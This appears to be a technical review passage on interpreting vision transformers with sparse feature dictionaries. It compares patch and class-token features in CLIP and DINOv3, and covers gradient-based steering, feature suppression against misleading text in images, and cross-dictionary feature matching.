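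Patch features can stay almost the same while the model's classifications change a lot. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few learned tokens to its image and text encoders. The table shows results for the classes used in the adaptation, along with the average number of features per class that were highly active both before and after adaptation, and the average number that were highly active only after.

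| Dataset | CLIP accuracy (%) | MaPLe accuracy (%) | Highly active in both | Newly highly active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.88 | 73.80 | 11.05 | 0.12 |
| Flowers102 | 56.32 | 88.07 | 10.81 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.61 | 73.07 | 6.90 | 4.10 |

Adaptation raised accuracy on the flower photographs by almost 32 points, while the main features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes which classes the existing features are associated with, although EuroSAT is the clearest exception.

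Some of that change may happen outside the image encoder, because MaPLe also changes the text vectors that CLIP compares with the image. The count can also miss changes within the image encoder. If a feature's activation rises from 1 to 10 on the same patches, its score stays the same.

### From a class-token feature back to patches

Gu and colleagues work in the other direction. They wanted images showing what a class-token feature represents, like those they had made for patch features, but their decoder generates images only from patch tokens, so they looked for changes to the patches that would change the class-token feature.

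They used their patch dictionary for DINOv3's second-to-last layer and trained a class-token dictionary with 4,096 features on the last layer's output. Both are BatchTopK dictionaries with k = 32. They left out SigLIP 2, which has no class token.

For one image, the method starts with the activation y of class-token feature c and calculates its gradient with respect to each patch vector:

$$g_p = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial v_p}$$

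The gradient is the direction in which a small change to patch p would raise the feature fastest. The method keeps the smallest set of patches, P, that holds at least 80 per cent of the total gradient norm. It then scores each patch feature j by multiplying its activation by the class-token feature's sensitivity to it:

$$q_{p,j} = g_p^{\top} n_j, \qquad \sigma_j = \sum_{p \in P} \big|f_j(v_p)\, q_{p,j}\big|$$

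The absolute value stops positive and negative effects at different patches from cancelling. A patch feature that isn't active anywhere in P scores 0, however sensitive the class-token feature is to it.

The K features with the highest scores form the set S. The method combines their directions, weighted by sensitivity, and scales the result to a total length of one:

$$d_p = \sum_{j \in S} q_{p,j}\, n_j, \qquad u_p = \frac{d_p}{\sqrt{\sum_{p \in P}\lVert d_p\rVert^2}}$$

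Finally, it edits the selected patches,

$$v'_p = v_p + s\,\lVert V\rVert_F\, u_p$$

where the norm of V is the length of all the image's patch vectors taken together. A strength s of 0.01 therefore moves the patches by 1 per cent of their combined length. The edited patches go through DINOv3's last layer, and the decoder turns them into a picture. In one example, a bird's neck gradually changes from brown to grey with black spots.

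The table shows the four highest-scoring patch features for one class-token feature.

| Patch feature | Average activation | Average sensitivity | Score | Rank by sensitivity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14716 | 339.67 | 0.016 | 79.14 | 3 |
| 10967 | 238.85 | 0.004 | 24.86 | 146 |
| 9392 | 59.24 | 0.008 | 18.21 | 20 |
| 7323 | 33.04 | 0.006 | 16.43 | 51 |

Feature 14716 is an "Elsewhere" feature of the kind Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, more active on the background than on the bird. It ranks first for all three class-token features that Gu and colleagues break down in detail, which they take as a sign that it helps represent an object's presence. But because this patch feature ranks first for all three, it can't explain how they differ. Steering only a few top features also changes many other class-token features, and Gu and colleagues partly attribute this to feature 14716.

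### Selected patch features against the full gradient

Gu and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that moves the same patches the same total distance along the full gradient. They tested 128 class-token features on five bird photographs each. They measured how much each class-token feature changed inside the model, then fed the decoded picture back into DINOv3 and measured the change again.

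| Strength s | Direction | Change inside the model | Change after decoding | Squared error in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Full gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01 | 256 patch features | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.00004 |
| 0.03 | Full gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.03 | 8 patch features | 30.3 | 13.7 | 0.0002 |
| 0.03 | 256 patch features | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.0003 |

Inside the model, the full gradient has more than three times the effect of 256 patch features, as expected, since the gradient is by definition the most effective direction for a small change. It also has the larger effect after decoding at a strength of 0.01. At 0.03, the decoded image breaks down and the class-token feature falls instead of rising. The patch features still raise it at strengths up to about 0.2, and they reach a higher peak.

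The patch features are therefore better for making pictures, but they capture only a small part of what the class-token feature is sensitive to. For very small edits, the ratio of the two changes inside the model equals the cosine similarity between the combined direction and the gradient. At a strength of 0.01 the ratio is 50.7/180.9, or 0.28, so the 256 features account for about 8 per cent (0.28²) of the gradient's squared length. This estimate is rough because the response isn't quite linear at this strength.

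Much of the rest may involve things that aren't in the image. When Gu and colleagues chose the top 128 patch features by sensitivity alone, 96 per cent of them were inactive in the selected patches. A class-token feature for grey necks could be sensitive to many patterns that a photograph of a brown-necked bird doesn't contain.

The selected features also affect other class-token features less. When more than 32 are used, the ratio of the target's change to the average change in other class-token features is higher than with the full gradient. Gu and colleagues also tried using the average difference between images with high and low activation, but this barely changed the target.

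Editing a class-token feature through the patches moves it in the intended direction 87.0 per cent of the time after decoding, compared with 64.4 per cent for edits to single patch features. The two tests aren't equally hard, because the class-token method calculates a new direction for each image, while the patch test uses one fixed direction per feature.

In another check, steering high-scoring patch features changed the class-token feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active patch features. Part of this gap arose because the high-scoring features had larger activations and so received larger edits. Per unit of edit, their effect was still about eight to ten times as large, so high scores do indicate influential features.

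### What a local gradient cannot establish

A gradient describes the effect of a small change to one image. It can miss evidence that is important but redundant. Suppose a class-token feature for water birds has the activation

$$y = \min(1,\; \text{webbed feet} + \text{flat beak})$$

where each part counts as 1 if it is visible. If both are visible, a small change to either leaves y at 1, so both gradients are zero. Yet removing both parts would switch the feature off.

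The method also covers only what the patches contribute during the last layer. The class token enters that layer already carrying information from all the earlier layers, and Gu and colleagues leave it unchanged. If most of a feature's activation comes from that information, the patch scores explain only the remainder. Replacing all the patches entering the last layer with average patches and then measuring y would show how large that remainder is.

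A patch feature can strongly influence a class-token feature without representing the same thing. For example, a patch feature for webbed feet can increase the activation of a class-token feature for ducks.

*TraceCLIP* (2026) offers a gradient-free alternative for CLIP. It splits the class token's attention update into each patch's contribution, then projects these contributions into CLIP's shared image-text space, where it can compare each one directly with text.

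With a patch dictionary, researchers could divide each part further, by feature. Let e be the encoder direction of class-token feature c, and let the α and W terms be the attention weights and copying matrices of the heads. Ignoring normalisation and the MLP, patch feature j contributes

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{p} \alpha_p^{h}\, f_j(v_p)\; e_c^{\top} W_{VO}^{h}\, n_j$$

to the input of feature c. This measures what the patches actually add, so it would give the webbed feet credit even when the beak alone is enough. It treats the attention weights as fixed, however, so it misses patch features that work by changing where the class token attends.

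### Steering one feature at every position

Joseph and colleagues test a feature's effect on CLIP's output by setting the feature's activation to a chosen strength at every position. They compare the resulting image vector with 5,000 words and convert the similarities into probabilities. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in these probabilities. If steering spreads all the probability evenly over n words that had almost none before, the score is about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to about ten words.

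A sample of 12,000 of the ReLU dictionary's 49,152 features was steered at a strength of 150 at layer 11, the last layer of CLIP B/32. Of these, 1,322 (11 per cent) passed the threshold. Steering about 100 of them, including a "dragon" feature, moved all the probability to a single word.

These effects can't come from the patches, because there is no attention after the last layer to carry a change from the patches to the class token. The steering must therefore have changed the class token too, although the paper's wording is "all patches". Bouanani and colleagues used two layer 11 dictionaries from the same library, one ReLU and one TopK, and describe both as covering all patch tokens including the class token. That description fits the ReLU dictionary, but for the TopK dictionary it conflicts with *Prisma*'s release list.

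At high strengths, even the image stops mattering. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the class token, and as the strength grows, normalisation leaves only that direction:

$$\text{LN}\big(v_{\text{class}} + (s - f_j)\,n_j\big) \;\to\; \text{LN}(n_j)$$

This explains why Joseph and colleagues saw no further change above a strength of 150. The score then mainly reflects which words the direction resembles in CLIP's output space, and researchers could calculate this from the weights without images. A feature that normally activates only on patches could still get a high score.

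Like CLIP's classification loss, the score also depends on how the evaluation scales the similarities. With unscaled cosine similarities, one word out of 5,000 could get at most about 0.15 per cent of the probability, so this evaluation must have scaled them up.

Features reach many more words than CLIP's own neurons do because there are many more features. In a sample of a quarter of each at layer 11, roughly 12,000 features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and 192 neurons reached about 50. On average, a neuron therefore reached more words than a feature did.

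To test how patches affect the output, researchers would have to steer only the patches, at layer 10 or earlier. They should also use activation strengths that occur in real images, since a feature may never naturally reach an activation of 150 on every patch.

### Suppressing features

Suppressing features is closer to normal use, because it removes something the image already activates. Joseph and colleagues did this to protect CLIP from misleading words written on photographs. They selected last-layer features that were more active on photographs with added words than on the originals, along with features that had similar directions. Suppressing these 495 features raised accuracy on three benchmarks, from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 and from 54 to 79. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

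Since this happened at the last layer, the improvement must again have come through the class token. Joseph and colleagues don't specify how they averaged activations when choosing the features. If they averaged over all tokens, the patches would have dominated the choice, and features chosen mainly for their activity on patches would also have mattered on the class token. That would be indirect evidence that the two kinds of token share some directions.

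In middle layers, suppressed features can act through both the patches and the class token. On CelebA, suppressing features linked to blond hair raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 77.78 to 81.11 per cent at layers 7 and 8. These percentages fit a group of 180 photographs, so the gain is only six. With looser selection rules, accuracy reached 86.67 per cent at layer 9, a gain of 16. The equivalent gain on Waterbirds was larger, from 22.43 to 36.6 per cent at layer 5.

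### Do the two dictionaries share features?

It is still an assumption that patch and class-token dictionaries learn the same features. Lim and colleagues compared their class-token and all-token dictionaries only by summary statistics, such as how often and how strongly features activate. Two dictionaries can have similar statistics without sharing any directions. Gu and colleagues show that patch features influence class-token features one layer later, but they don't report how similar the two sets of feature directions are.

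Indirect evidence is mixed on whether class and patch tokens share features. In Fel and colleagues' all-token dictionary for DINOv2, all but one of the features that describe the class token also activate on other tokens. However, class tokens were so rare in training that learning features just for them would have done little to reduce the training loss. Marouani and colleagues found that DINOv2's class and patch tokens are nearly unrelated after normalisation, which suggests that they don't share features.

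Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, provide a method that could help. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet and fitted class-token dictionaries at different layers and stages of training. They then compared features by how similarly they rank the same images, using Spearman correlation, in two ways:

- They applied one dictionary to vectors from another layer or training stage and checked whether each feature still ranked the images in the same order.
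- They trained a separate dictionary on the other vectors and looked for the feature with the most similar ranking.

The higher of the two correlations is the final score. By this measure, features tend to move towards earlier layers, mostly early in training. Fewer than about 4 per cent move towards deeper layers at any point examined. The study covers only class tokens, and Järve and colleagues describe the comparison with patch tokens as an open question. Their results suggest that researchers should compare dictionaries across several layers, since a feature may be clearest at a different depth in class tokens than in patch tokens.

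Applying the method to patches would require pooling, because a patch feature has many activations per image. The pooling rule could itself cause a poor match, so researchers would need to try several. They would also have to account for chance, because with 1,000 images and 16,384 unrelated patch features, the best correlation for a given class-token feature would still be about 0.13. Sparse features could make this problem worse, because most of their activations are tied at zero.

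Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that two features are the same, since webbed feet and ducks appear in the same photographs. Comparing the features' directions would help. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 49,152 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so real matches should have a much higher similarity. They should also be nearly as good as matches between two class-token dictionaries trained from different random starting points.

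The other test is to apply a class-token dictionary directly to patches. Researchers should first remove the difference between the average class token and the average patch, because that difference alone may make the dictionary fail. Both tests could start with *Prisma*'s existing dictionaries for CLIP B/32.

Outlier patch tokens are a promising place to look for features shared with the class token. In DINOv2-Large, a single outlier token predicts an image's ImageNet class almost as well as the class token does, so features that activate mainly on outliers may resemble class-token features more than features for fur or feathers do.
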